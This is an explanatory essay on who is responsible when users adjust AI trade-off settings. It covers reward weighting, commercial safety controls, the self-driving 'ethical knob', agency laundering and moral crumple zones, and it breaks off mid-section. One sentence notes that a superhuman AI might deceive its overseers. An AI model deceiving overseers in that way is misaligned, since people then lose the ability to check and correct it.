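# User-selected trade-offs and responsibility for AI behaviour

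## What users can set and what developers have already decided

A trade-off setting lets the people who deploy or use an AI system change how it balances competing aims, such as helpfulness and caution, or speed and thoroughness. The setting may be a slider, mode, profile or threshold. The company that built the system has already decided which aims can be adjusted, how to measure them and how far the setting can move. People disagree about who should be responsible when something goes wrong. Some think a record of the chosen setting makes responsibility clear. Others think the choice hides what the company did, and others would divide responsibility according to what each party could control.

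Suppose a firm that advises new parents licenses a language model and uses it to build a medicines assistant with a slider from "cautious" to "helpful". A father who is tired of being told to ring a pharmacist moves the slider most of the way to "helpful" and asks how much of a painkiller to give his daughter. The assistant states a dose suitable for an older child without asking her age. He gives it to her, and she falls ill. The company behind the model responds to complaints by saying that the father chose the setting. He did, and the assistant would have asked her age if he had set the slider nearer "cautious". But someone else made it possible for users to choose a setting at which the assistant would answer without asking.

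The company that built the model is the developer. The advice firm that used the model in its service and gave parents a slider is the deployer. The father is the user, and his daughter is a third party, because the system affected her but she chose neither the system nor its setting. One organisation can hold two of these roles. OpenAI, for instance, develops and deploys the models behind ChatGPT. A deployer can also choose one setting for all users and never show them that it exists.

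### How a setting reaches the system's behaviour

Training needs numbers, so the developer has to find a measure for each objective. For language models the measure is often the output of a second model, called a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer fits the reward model to those judgements. In the standard method, as He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, set it out, the fitting maximises the average of

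log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

where x is the prompt, y_w the answer people preferred, y_l the answer they rejected, r the score, and σ a function that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. He and colleagues observe that this procedure commits the system to a single average preference of the developer's choosing.

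With two objectives the developer needs a way to combine the scores, and the simplest is a weighted sum:

score = w1 × r1 + w2 × r2

Here r1 might be the helpfulness score and r2 the caution score, and the weights w1 and w2 add up to 1. A slider can work just by setting w1. The table applies the formula to invented scores for four answers the father might have received.

| Possible answer | Helpfulness (r1) | Caution (r2) | Total at w1 = 0.2 | Total at w1 = 0.5 | Total at w1 = 0.8 |
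|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a dose at once | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Asks the child's age, then states a dose with a warning | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Declines and refers him to a pharmacist | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Explains how the drug works, without a dose | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

If the system always gives the answer with the highest total, it declines when w1 is below one third, asks the child's age when w1 is between one third and two thirds, and states a dose immediately when w1 is higher. A father who moves the slider from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore sees no change, but if he moves it from 0.65 to 0.70, the system gives a dose without asking the child's age. Real systems change less abruptly because their answers are partly random and training smooths the result, but equal changes in a weight may still produce unequal changes in behaviour.

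The explanation of the drug is not the best answer at any weight, because asking the age first scores higher on both objectives. The other three answers make up the Pareto front, the set of available behaviours that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. The front depends on what the developer has managed to build. If better training produced an answer that scored 0.9 on both objectives, that answer would replace all three, and the father would have no trade-off to make on this question.

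For most of the field's history, engineers set the weights themselves. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the process with a water reservoir that has to generate power, irrigate farms and avoid floods. An engineer assigns a large penalty to a flood, a smaller penalty to each period of unmet irrigation demand and a reward to power, then trains the system and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. The engineer is guessing both what the government responsible for the reservoir wants and what a change in the numbers will do, since doubling the reward for power, for example, does not reliably double the power generated.

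Hayes and colleagues conclude that the routine leaves engineers making decisions that belong to someone else. They also think it produces worse systems, and cite two studies of a wet clutch, a part that has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The earlier study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results; the later one compared several ways of combining them and found some that did better. Hayes and colleagues propose computing many policies in advance and showing the decision-makers what each would deliver on every objective. The father, by contrast, could only move a slider between two adjectives, with no account of what any position would do.

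A steerable model lets users set the weights without developers having to train a separate model for each combination. He and colleagues put the user's weights in front of the prompt as a row of markers and numbers, and vary the numbers during training so that a single model learns to respond to them. Their method rewards a high weighted score and penalises any large gap between the average scores and the weights, which makes sense only after somebody has put the two on comparable scales. In a toy task, a simulated fisherman could either catch fish or gather wood. One steerable model followed the requested mix along the Pareto front, whereas separate models trained on plain weighted sums, with weights on wood from 0.1 to 0.9, tended to pursue one good and neglect the other. The method also fits a language model of seven billion parameters on a single workstation graphics card, so cost is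 no great obstacle to offering users this control.

### Five decisions that come before the user's

Whatever the technique, a user who adjusts a setting acts after the developer has made five decisions.

1. The developer picks the objectives. The father could trade helpfulness against caution because those two were on offer. If nobody had built in an objective for the interests of people outside the conversation, no position of the slider would have given his daughter's interests a weight of their own.

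2. Each objective needs a measure, and each measure a scale. A caution score might reward asking about age, or it might reward disclaimers, and the same weight has different effects in the two cases.

3. The menu sets the limits of the choice: how many positions the control has, where it stops, and what behaviour lies behind each position. A developer can offer a whole front, three points on it, or a range that leaves out the most cautious answers altogether.

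4. One of those positions has to be the default, the setting that applies when nobody changes it.

5. Finally the developer settles who may change the setting. It can reserve the control for itself, give it to deployers, or let deployers pass it on to users.

Deployers often change some of these decisions later. The advice firm could have cut off the top third of the slider or started it at "cautious", but it could hardly have changed how the developer measured caution.

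### Controls on offer in 2026

Commercial controls look simpler than a steerable model. The closest to a literal slider are in the Gemini API, which other firms use to build on Google's models. Google's current guide, *Safety settings*, lists five adjustable filters, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get round the filters. Each has four settings: Off, Block few, Block some and Block most. The default for Gemini 2.5 and later models is Off, and Google justifies this by pointing to the safety already built into the models. The deployer sets the filters when it builds its application, and users can adjust them only if the deployer allows it.

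A stricter threshold on these filters blocks more harmful text, but also more harmless text. Google's example of an application that needs a looser setting is a video game whose dialogue includes more content rated as dangerous. When a filter catches a reply, the application receives an error instead of the text, so a stricter setting withholds more answers but doesn't make the model write more careful ones. The filters act on the probability that content is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm would be. Google points out that "The robot punched me" might rate as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would call the latter more severe. A deployer who chooses Block few therefore can't assume that it will still catch the worst material.

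Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for users of its Firebase app-building platform, describes built-in protections against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons that no customer can alter. Google has also changed the default settings over time. An earlier version of the guide set every category to Block some unless the deployer chose otherwise. Another version gave newer stable models a default of Block none for most categories and kept Block some for the others; it also included a civic integrity category, which is missing from the current list. A deployer who switched to a newer model without changing the settings could therefore end up with less filtering than before.

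OpenAI's main control is written instructions, ranked by who gives them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, has five levels of authority: Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. ("Developer" there means a customer who builds on OpenAI's models, that is, a deployer.) Nobody outside OpenAI can override rules at the top two levels, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping with catastrophic harm. Deployers and users can change the defaults below those levels, but the deployer's instructions outrank the user's. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates defaults that shift with context, such as tone, from those that change only on explicit instruction, such as truthfulness and objectivity. Asking for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing, but a user who wants a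 different factual stance has to request it explicitly. OpenAI says it requires this so that the change stays visible.

This control covers both style and substance. An instruction can say almost anything, so its range is wide and hard to survey. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know what instructions a deployer has given, and that deployers may not know of system messages that OpenAI has inserted. Users, who rank below both, can therefore choose a balance without knowing that OpenAI and the deployer have already shifted it. The document describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI says that its released models do not yet fully match that description.

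OpenAI sets the ranking and revises it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the top two levels had equal authority until September 2025, when OpenAI raised Root above System. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, an aggregator's copy of company announcements, reports that on 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the guidance around five values, adjusted some defaults and removed most of the detailed advice on style.

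In early 2026, ChatGPT users could trade speed against quality by choosing lighter or more extended reasoning than the Standard level of the GPT-5.2 Thinking model. On 10 January, OpenAI shortened reasoning at the Standard and Light levels because it had observed that users preferred faster replies. It also shortened Extended by mistake, and restored it on 4 February. Until then, people who had chosen Extended got less reasoning than before under the same label, and a record of their choice would not have shown the change.

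ChatGPT users can adjust its warmth, enthusiasm, use of headers and lists, and use of emojis, according to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*. Each can be set to more, less or default, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported when the settings launched in December 2025. Users can also replace the Default personality with Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. OpenAI says in its help page on personalities that they change neither what ChatGPT can do nor the safety rules it follows, so by the company's account all of these settings affect only style.

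OpenAI's sample replies suggest that the boundary is a little less firm. When the question is whether someone is overthinking an hour's silence after a message, the Professional reply is that they probably are, while the Efficient reply is that no conclusion is possible without more data. When the question is whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, the Efficient reply is that it is possible within limits, and the Candid reply is "not really". OpenAI chose these examples to show differences in voice, so they prove little about ordinary use. Still, in these cases, a user who assumed that personality affected only manners would have received a different answer depending on which one they chose.

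### Four senses of "responsible"

The developer in the father's case makes a claim about responsibility when it points to the slider, and "responsibility" can mean at least four things.

The least demanding kind of responsibility is causal contribution, which a party has if the outcome would have been different had it acted differently. The father contributed by moving the slider, the advice firm by offering it to parents, and the developer by training a model that states a dose without asking for an age. Finding that one party contributed does not rule out the others.

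To be morally responsible for something is to deserve praise or blame for it. Philosophers usually tie this to having control over what one does and some understanding of the possible consequences. The father controlled the slider but had little idea what it did, since he hadn't been told that beyond a certain point the assistant would stop asking how old his daughter was. The developer could have found that out by testing.

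Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability in 2007 as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum could be a regulator, a court, a professional body or a parliament. A company can be accountable in this sense without being at fault, and it can escape accountability for its faults if no forum has the power to question it. The way a developer combines a system's objectives also affects what explanation can be given. Hayes and colleagues imagine asking why a robot broke a vase. A system with one combined score can report only that swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have spared the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and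 people could then argue about whether that was a sensible trade-off.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The law sometimes imposes it on a party that did nothing wrong, and companies use contracts to shift some of its cost to one another.

A setting can change one of these without changing the others. If the advice firm kept a log of every slider position, a regulator could more easily establish who had chosen what, which would help with accountability, but the father would have known no more about the risk when he chose. A clear warning beside the slider would give him a larger share of the blame for ignoring it, but the developer's causal contribution would not change. The daughter would have had no say in either case, and whether she could recover damages, and from whom, would depend on the law where she lives.

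## The case that handing over the trade-off makes responsibility clearer

There is a serious argument for letting people other than the developer make such choices, and for thinking that this makes it easier to say who is responsible for what, even if it sounds like an excuse when the developer tells the father that he chose the setting himself. The argument comes mainly from researchers who build systems with several objectives, and from philosophers and lawyers who write about self-driving cars. They object that if nobody else can set the balance, an engineer sets it while getting the system to work.

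### The council and the reservoir

Hayes and colleagues use a water reservoir to illustrate hand-tuned rewards, and the example also shows why they object to them. Farmers downstream need water in the irrigation season, so the operator has to store it over the winter and spring. A fuller lake irrigates more land but floods more easily, and people on the shore want the level kept within a range that is safe and suitable for recreation. The operator also has to account for hydropower, boats and flood protection further downstream. An engineer who picks a number for the flood penalty is therefore deciding how much avoided crop loss would justify a slightly greater chance of a flood.

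Hayes and colleagues would leave that decision to a local council or a government. Engineers would compute the policies in advance, and the council or government would choose one after seeing the expected results of each. The people affected could compare the policies through their representatives, and nobody would have to put a number on the harm of a flood. People find it hard to state such preferences as numbers, and a weighted sum cannot express some of them at all.

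Handing over the trade-off makes responsibility clearer because the choice goes to a body that already has to answer for it. If the town floods, residents can ask the council why it accepted that level of risk, and the council can't claim it didn't know, because the engineers had shown it the figures. Under the older method, the council could blame the software, and the engineers could truthfully reply that nobody had told them what the town would tolerate. Records also help when the decision-makers change. Hayes and colleagues give the example of governments that plan military purchases ten or fifteen years ahead. A new government could switch to another precomputed plan, at some cost, and an auditor could later see which plan each government had chosen.

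Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, extend the argument to AI systems in general. They were replying to other researchers' claim that maximising a single reward could be enough to produce intelligence. They give the example of a self-driving car, which has to balance travel time and energy use against the harm it might do to its occupants, other people, animals and property. Its engineers are probably neither ethicists nor lawyers, and they may not be responsible for putting the car on the road. Whoever is responsible will need a clear explanation of the trade-offs available in different situations. Vamplew and colleagues add that people disagree about ethics and change their priorities, so nobody should expect to specify the right balance in one go.

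Nine of the twelve people who wrote this paper also worked on the guide by Hayes and colleagues, so the paper is not independent support. The argument is also stronger for engineers than for their employers. An engineer may have no say in whether a car goes on sale, but the company does. Even if the company accepts that its engineers are the wrong people to choose the balance, it could still have to answer for the choices it offers everyone else.

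### Finding out what to repair

Vamplew and colleagues want people to keep checking a system after they have chosen a setting, in what they call a review-and-adjust cycle. While it is learning, the system computes policies to suit every balance of the objectives that someone might want. A person, or the system itself using feedback, selects one of these policies, and the system acts on it. An overseer, who could be a person or another AI system, then reviews the outcome, either because something went wrong or as part of a regular inspection. The repair depends on what the overseer finds, as the table shows for the medicines assistant.

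| What the review finds | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system followed its setting, and people dislike the result | Choose another setting, with no retraining | The assistant correctly rated an immediate dose as low on caution, but the slider gave caution too little weight |
| The system's estimates were wrong, or too uncertain in an unfamiliar situation | Train the system further on the same objectives | The assistant scored an immediate dose at 0.6 for caution when the right score was 0.2 |
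| An objective is missing | Change the system itself | No objective covers the interests of the child who will take the medicine |

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the missing objective with a system that controls traffic in part of a city and treats pollution as a single quantity. A map then shows high pollution around a school. The solution is to use two objectives, one for overall pollution and one for pollution near places such as schools and hospitals. Giving total pollution more weight might have reduced it somewhere other than the school.

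Vamplew and colleagues illustrate an unfamiliar situation with a parrot loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage to products and output. If it can tell that it is uncertain, it can ask a responsible person what to do, or shut down safely if it can't reach one. If the parrot is already flying into the production line, the system has to act at once and then report what it did, so that people can judge whether they would have wanted it.

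A wrong estimate and a wrong priority can cause the same accident, which makes them hard to tell apart. Hayes and colleagues' robot, for example, broke the vase to avoid adding half a percentage point to the risk of bumping into the dog. Its owner might think the robot had overestimated the danger to the dog, or she might accept the estimate but think such a small risk was worth taking, especially if a bump would only have annoyed the dog.

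A recorded setting could settle which complaint is right. Suppose tests after the accident confirm that swerving would have raised the risk of hitting the dog by half a percentage point. Suppose also that the robot was certain to break the vase unless it swerved, and that it compared the two outcomes with a weighted sum. It should have sacrificed the vase only if hitting the dog counted more than 200 times as much as breaking the vase. If the log shows a weight of 500, the robot did what its setting required, and investigators can ask who chose that number. If the log shows 50, the setting can't explain the accident. The robot must have estimated the extra risk to the dog at more than two percentage points, and changing the setting wouldn't correct that error.

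This works only if investigators know what weight the setting stood for. A log that recorded the father's slider as "most of the way to helpful" would not be enough. The argument is also based on how such systems work, and no evidence yet shows that real inquiries reach better conclusions with these records. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an AI system of superhuman ability might deceive its overseers or reason in ways they couldn't follow, but they would still rather attempt oversight.

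### Asking the passenger

The argument becomes more personal when the person choosing might die. Jason Millar, a philosopher who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Canada, described such a case in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). You are travelling in a self-driving car along a single-lane mountain road when a child runs out and trips, blocking the entrance to a tunnel. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill you.

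Millar's main concern was who should decide how the car responds, more than what it should do. He argued that the choice is effectively an end-of-life decision for the passenger, and that engineers have no correct answer to find. Medicine leaves comparable decisions to patients, who may refuse chemotherapy or resuscitation even if their doctor disagrees. A doctor who overrides the patient acts paternalistically, and Millar thought a manufacturer does the same when it builds a fixed response into the car.

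Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, developed the comparison using the example of a patient who can't switch off her implanted defibrillator, a device that shocks a failing heart back into rhythm. If she doesn't want to be resuscitated, the device will carry out somebody else's decision. Millar calls it a moral proxy because it acts on behalf of whoever set it. He concludes that owners or passengers ought to be morally responsible for a self-driving car's settings in cases like the tunnel, and that designers should try to build in the options that allow this.

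Three legal scholars at the University of Bologna worked out what the law might make of such an option. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a control with three positions. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save other people, in egoistic mode it does the reverse, and in impartial mode it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. They consider three unavoidable accidents:

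- The car can kill several pedestrians ahead or swerve and kill one passer-by.
- The car can kill one pedestrian or swerve and kill its passenger.
- The car can kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger.

In all three cases, a human driver who had not caused the danger might go unpunished for staying on course. In the first, the law treats deliberately killing one person as worse than letting several die. In the other two, the driver could plead necessity, a defence for people who harm someone else to escape a serious and present danger.

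A programmer who decides in advance what the car will do is in a weaker position, because they can't claim merely to have let events take their course and their own life isn't at stake. Contissa and colleagues doubt that any jurisdiction would accept a programmer's choice to kill several pedestrians to save one passenger. The knob returns the choice to the passenger, whose life is in danger and who might therefore have the necessity defence. That defence would remove criminal liability, but the passenger might still have to pay compensation, and Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic mode.

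They also think that the knob avoids a commercial problem. They cite online surveys from June 2015 in which most participants wanted other people to travel in cars that minimised deaths, but preferred their own car to protect its passengers. If the law required cars to be impartial, many people might refuse to use them. If manufacturers were free to choose, competition would push them to protect customers at the expense of pedestrians. With the knob, owners who wanted that protection would at least have to choose it openly.

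The necessity defence is the weakest part of the account. Contissa and colleagues say it requires a present danger and a proportionate response, but a passenger who sets the knob at home is in no danger. They accept that choosing in advance prevents the passenger from claiming merely to have let people die, but think the necessity defence may still apply. They leave open how far the law should let passengers put their own safety first when the car can only estimate the risks.

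Manufacturers have a simpler reason to like adjustable ethics, since the settings could shift liability from the car maker to the owner. *Self-driving cars need ‘adjustable ethics’ set by owners*, a 2014 article in The Conversation, presented them this way but conceded that the maker might still be at fault for offering the choice. Lin (2014), in *Here’s a terrible idea*, treated the possible shift in liability as a reason for users to be wary. The Conversation article also reported a survey in which 44% of respondents wanted to choose how the car would behave in an emergency, about 33% would leave that to lawmakers, and only 12% to the manufacturer.

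### Customisation within bounds

OpenAI made a similar case for AI assistants in a February 2023 post called *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* It argued that users should be able to customise an assistant's behaviour within limits set by society, even if this produced answers that OpenAI strongly disagreed with, because a company that settled all these questions alone would concentrate too much power in its own hands. OpenAI also warned that unlimited customisation would help people misuse the technology and produce assistants that merely amplified their users' beliefs, so some limits would always remain.

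OpenAI's current policy, the Model Spec, keeps that structure of adjustable defaults within fixed rules. OpenAI writes the fixed rules itself, although the 2023 post referred to limits defined by society.

The 2023 argument is about who has the authority to decide. It gives OpenAI a reason to let users choose, but holding users responsible for the results requires a further argument.

### From choosing a weight to answering for the result

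The arithmetic in *The Ethical Knob* shows why. Contissa and colleagues also describe a continuous version of the knob, where the passenger's life has weight x and a third party's life has weight 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability that the person will die and takes the course with the lower total. A passenger who sets x to 0.6 values their own life at one and a half times a stranger's. Suppose that swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and going straight on has a 0.9 chance of killing a pedestrian:

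swerve: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

straight on: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

With the passenger's setting at 0.6, the car swerves if it puts the pedestrian's chance of dying above 0.75 and goes straight on if it puts it lower. A car that estimated 0.7 when the true figure was 0.9 would therefore drive at a pedestrian it should have avoided. The passenger can fairly answer for the 0.6, but the car made the estimate, and the passenger had no way to check it.

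Millar's appeal to informed consent also sets a demanding standard. A patient's consent counts only if the patient can understand what it implies, gives it freely, has a reasonably full set of options and can withdraw it later. Millar therefore distrusts default settings, since people haven't knowingly agreed to a default that was never explained to them. The father chose freely and could have moved the slider back, but he didn't understand what his choice implied. Informed consent is the strongest argument for giving him a slider, but it also undermines the developer's attempt to use the slider to avoid responsibility.

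The child in front of the tunnel hasn't consented to anything. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, which studies practical ethics, rejects Millar's medical analogy for this reason and proposes one in which two patients need the same life-saving organ transplant. Neither patient could settle who gets the organ by consenting to receive it. The reservoir example partly avoids this problem because residents who might be flooded can vote against the council, while pedestrians have no such power over a passenger. Compulsory insurance might compensate pedestrians or their families, but it would give them no say in the setting.

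Even well-informed consent has limits. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* argues that a patient's consent can't excuse an AI tool that falls short of proper standards of safety and effectiveness, because patients can't assess or correct its faults. Someone who agrees to an operation accepts its risks, but doesn't excuse a careless surgeon. Likewise, a user who understands the slider and chooses "helpful" accepts less caution, but not a faulty measure of caution. The user is answerable for preferring that balance to the others on offer, given what they knew about the options.

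### What stays with the developer

None of these writers would let the developer withdraw after supplying a control. Hayes and colleagues recommend that designers gather information about what the user wants, decide which kinds of policy to allow, work out which set of policies to compute, choose an algorithm and design a way for the user to select a policy.

Some of the decisions affect safety directly. Hayes and colleagues would rule out any reservoir policy that included a random chance of opening the gates and draining the lake onto the town, however good its other results. Designers also have to know whether users care about the average result or about each occasion. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who is usually on time but sometimes late, which is acceptable to a flexible employer but not to one who fines every late arrival. A parent asking about a dose cares about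 each occasion, because a good average across thousands of answers doesn't help if the answer they get is wrong.

Vamplew and colleagues call it a moral imperative for designers to build systems that other people can review and adjust. In *The Ethical Knob*, the manufacturer has to provide the control, make sure the car carries out the passenger's choice, and deal with cases the knob doesn't settle. When the choice is between several pedestrians and one passer-by, the passenger's life is not at stake, so the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths. In impartial mode, when there are equal numbers of people on both sides, the car needs a tie-breaking rule or has to choose at random.

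In the Robohub article, Millar warned that asking for the driver's input on every possible crash would unreasonably hinder designers and delay the safety benefits of self-driving cars. He proposed that designers follow medicine, where doctors seek explicit consent only for decisions serious enough to warrant it. Designers would then have to judge which decisions were serious enough, and passengers might never learn about the rest.

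## The case that it hides the developer's choices

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thinks letting car owners choose their car's ethics would be a terrible idea. In his 2014 example, you lose your mind and aim your car at five people. The car takes over the steering and swerves, which saves them but kills one person standing to the side. Lin points out that people could blame the manufacturer whatever the car did. The swerve killed someone who would otherwise have lived, but if the car had stayed on course, the manufacturer would have ignored five people it could have saved.

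An ethics dial seems to let the manufacturer avoid responsibility for a crash, because whatever happened, the manufacturer could say that the car had followed its owner's instructions. Besides settings like those on the ethical knob, Lin imagines one that keeps the owner's legal costs down.

Big Think's *An Ethics Meter Next to the Odometer?* reports Lin's view that giving consumers this responsibility is a bad idea. Owners who wanted more control would also take on blame that might otherwise fall on the company, which would still be making ethical decisions. Stanford CIS's *When a robot takes the wheel, who's in charge?* quotes an email in which Lin wrote that any judgement to hit one thing to avoid another is an ethical decision. He added that manufacturers would probably love to build autonomous machines without taking responsibility for them, but that this was "wishful thinking".

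The email was about unavoidable crashes in general, but its point also applies to the dial. Somebody at the company had to decide that a car could reasonably aim to keep its owner's legal costs down when a life was at stake. An owner who picks that setting may deserve blame, but she couldn't have picked it if the company hadn't offered it. Formosa (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, proposes a compromise on the ethical knob, with mandatory default settings and limited control for users. Owners would then have less choice, but somebody would still be responsible for the defaults.

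### Agency laundering

Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), use the term "agency laundering" for what Lin suspected manufacturers of wanting. In their account, people can launder their agency by mixing their own decisions with some other process so that nobody asks for their reasons, much as criminals mix illegal money with the takings of a legitimate business to hide where it came from.

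The first example involves no technology. The chair of a university department wants to stop teaching phlogiston studies. She has the authority to do this herself but wants to avoid a row with the colleagues who teach it, so she hands the curriculum to a committee that she fills with people she knows want the subject gone. When the phlogiston specialists complain, she tells them the committee made the decision.

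Rubel and colleagues say that a person, A, launders her agency when all five of these conditions hold:

1. A is morally responsible with respect to some domain X.
2. A ensures that B, which may be a process, a person or an entity, has some causal responsibility with respect to X.
3. A ascribes morally relevant qualities to B's actions, such as relevance, neutrality or reliability, whether explicitly or implicitly.
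4. By doing 2 and 3, A obscures the scope of her causal responsibility with respect to X.
5. Because of 4, A fails to account adequately for events within X for which she is morally responsible.

The chair is responsible for the curriculum, gives the committee a say in changing it, and implies that its members will weigh the evidence fairly. This hides that she arranged the result. Her colleagues can ask why she set up a committee, but they don't know to ask why she wanted the subject dropped.

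Rubel and colleagues think this is wrong even if dropping the subject was a good decision. In their view, being morally responsible for something means being someone others can fairly ask for reasons, and the chair has made sure that people ask somebody else.

Rubel and colleagues treat two of Uber's practices differently. Uber's app reminds drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, which may persuade them to keep working. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering, because Uber has openly described it as an incentive. The app also predicts when high demand will raise fares and prompts drivers to work at those times. If enough drivers respond, the extra supply brings fares back down, and a driver who went to Times Square on New Year's Eve for the higher rate may not get it. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said the market set these fares. Rubel and colleagues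 call this laundering, because Uber designed the pricing system and sent the prompts that helped to make the higher fares disappear.

### The slider, condition by condition

The medicines assistant easily meets the first two conditions. The developer is responsible for how its model behaves at the settings it supports. The advice firm shares that responsibility because it offered parents the slider, but Rubel and colleagues require only that A have some general responsibility for the area. By supporting the slider, the developer also made the father one of the causes of what happened.

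The third condition concerns what the developer implies about the father's choice. If the developer answers a complaint by saying that he chose the setting, it suggests that he knew what he was choosing and got what he wanted. By putting the word "cautious" on the slider, the developer may also promise more than it measured. Rubel and colleagues describe a similar problem in Houston, where the school district fired teachers based on a formula and defended it as a reliable measure of student progress. Even if the formula did measure students' progress reliably, that is different from measuring one teacher's contribution to it. Similarly, a score that rewards disclaimers could be reliable without measuring the kind of caution a parent needs.

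Whether the slider meets the fourth condition depends on what the developer tells people. The developer could have found by testing that the assistant stops asking the child's age once the weight on helpfulness passes two thirds, and it could have trained the model to ask at every setting. If it mentions neither fact, the father's choice of setting looks like the whole explanation for why the assistant didn't ask. Publishing both facts would make the developer's own choices much less hidden.

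The fifth condition is about the answer to the complaint. The family wants to know why an assistant for parents would ever state a dose without asking a child's age. The father's choice explains why it happened that evening, but not why a setting that allowed it was available. Only the companies can explain that, and in this case the developer has not.

The first three conditions hold for almost any trade-off setting, including harmless ones, so the charge of laundering depends on the last two. A developer can meet those two long after designing the system. Rubel and colleagues imagine a toy that learns its way around a home and knocks over a toddler. A manufacturer that sold the toy without proper testing may already have done wrong, but it launders its agency if it then claims that nobody could have foreseen what the toy would learn. Likewise, a developer could offer a slider in good faith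 and start laundering its agency when the first complaint arrives.

### When responsibility passes to a person

Most of the cases in the paper concern responsibility passed to software, but the definition allows B to be a person, and the chair passes her responsibility to a committee. A user differs from that committee because the chair picked its members and knew how they would vote, whereas the developer doesn't know where any particular father will set the slider. But the developer may know from its logs how many users go past two thirds, and from testing what the assistant tells them when they do. It can therefore foresee that some child will get the wrong dose, even though it doesn't know which child.

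A developer could also rig the choice by limiting the options. If it wanted an assistant that never irritated users with questions, it could offer only settings at which the assistant didn't ask any. Parents could choose freely among these settings, but every choice would give the developer what it wanted.

Of the paper's cases, the one about Facebook is closest to a user control. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that advertisers on Facebook could target people in the category "Jew hater". Facebook explained that its algorithms had built such categories from what users typed into their profiles. Rubel and colleagues accept that those users were to blame for what they wrote, as was any advertiser who targeted them, but say this does little to settle Facebook's own responsibility for the system that connected them. They leave open whether David Cameron laundered his agency when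 he passed the decision on Britain's membership of the European Union to voters in a referendum.

The account therefore extends to users, with a small change to the third condition. A company that passes responsibility to an algorithm will usually stress that the algorithm is neutral or reliable, while one that passes it to a user will stress that the choice was free and informed. The consequences also differ. People don't resent an algorithm as they would a person, but they can blame a user, such as a father, who can also blame himself.

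### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the tank that mattered, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the auxiliary pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had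 kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and one of them had pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. Elish points out that, under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The rules don't cover failures in how the pilot and autopilot work together, so those failures are attributed to the pilot. A developer can defend a trade-off setting in the same way, by saying that the system did what the setting required and that any mistake must lie in the setting the user chose.

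Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. Its technicians couldn't tell that it had malfunctioned. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the error to the software. Elish expects moral crumple zones mostly right after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

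Elish studied a few famous accidents and how the American media covered them, so her work can't show how often blame goes to the wrong person. The operators she studied were professionals reacting to emergencies, while the father wasn't rushed. His choice also made a real difference, so he may deserve some of the blame. But like the operators at Three Mile Island, he had no way to measure what mattered. Elish also worries that people who think they are at fault may not use their legal rights, and a father who accepts that he chose the setting may never ask why he was able to choose it.

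### Engineers who place responsibility elsewhere

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI systems for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (2022; journal version 2023). They found something less deliberate than laundering, which suggests that someone knows the truth and keeps quiet about it.

Widder and Nafus recruited people through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid services and referrals from earlier participants. The sample covered four continents and included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals, as well as university researchers and contributors to open-source projects. All but one identified as men. The interviews lasted between half an hour and two hours, and Widder and Nafus looked for themes as they went along.

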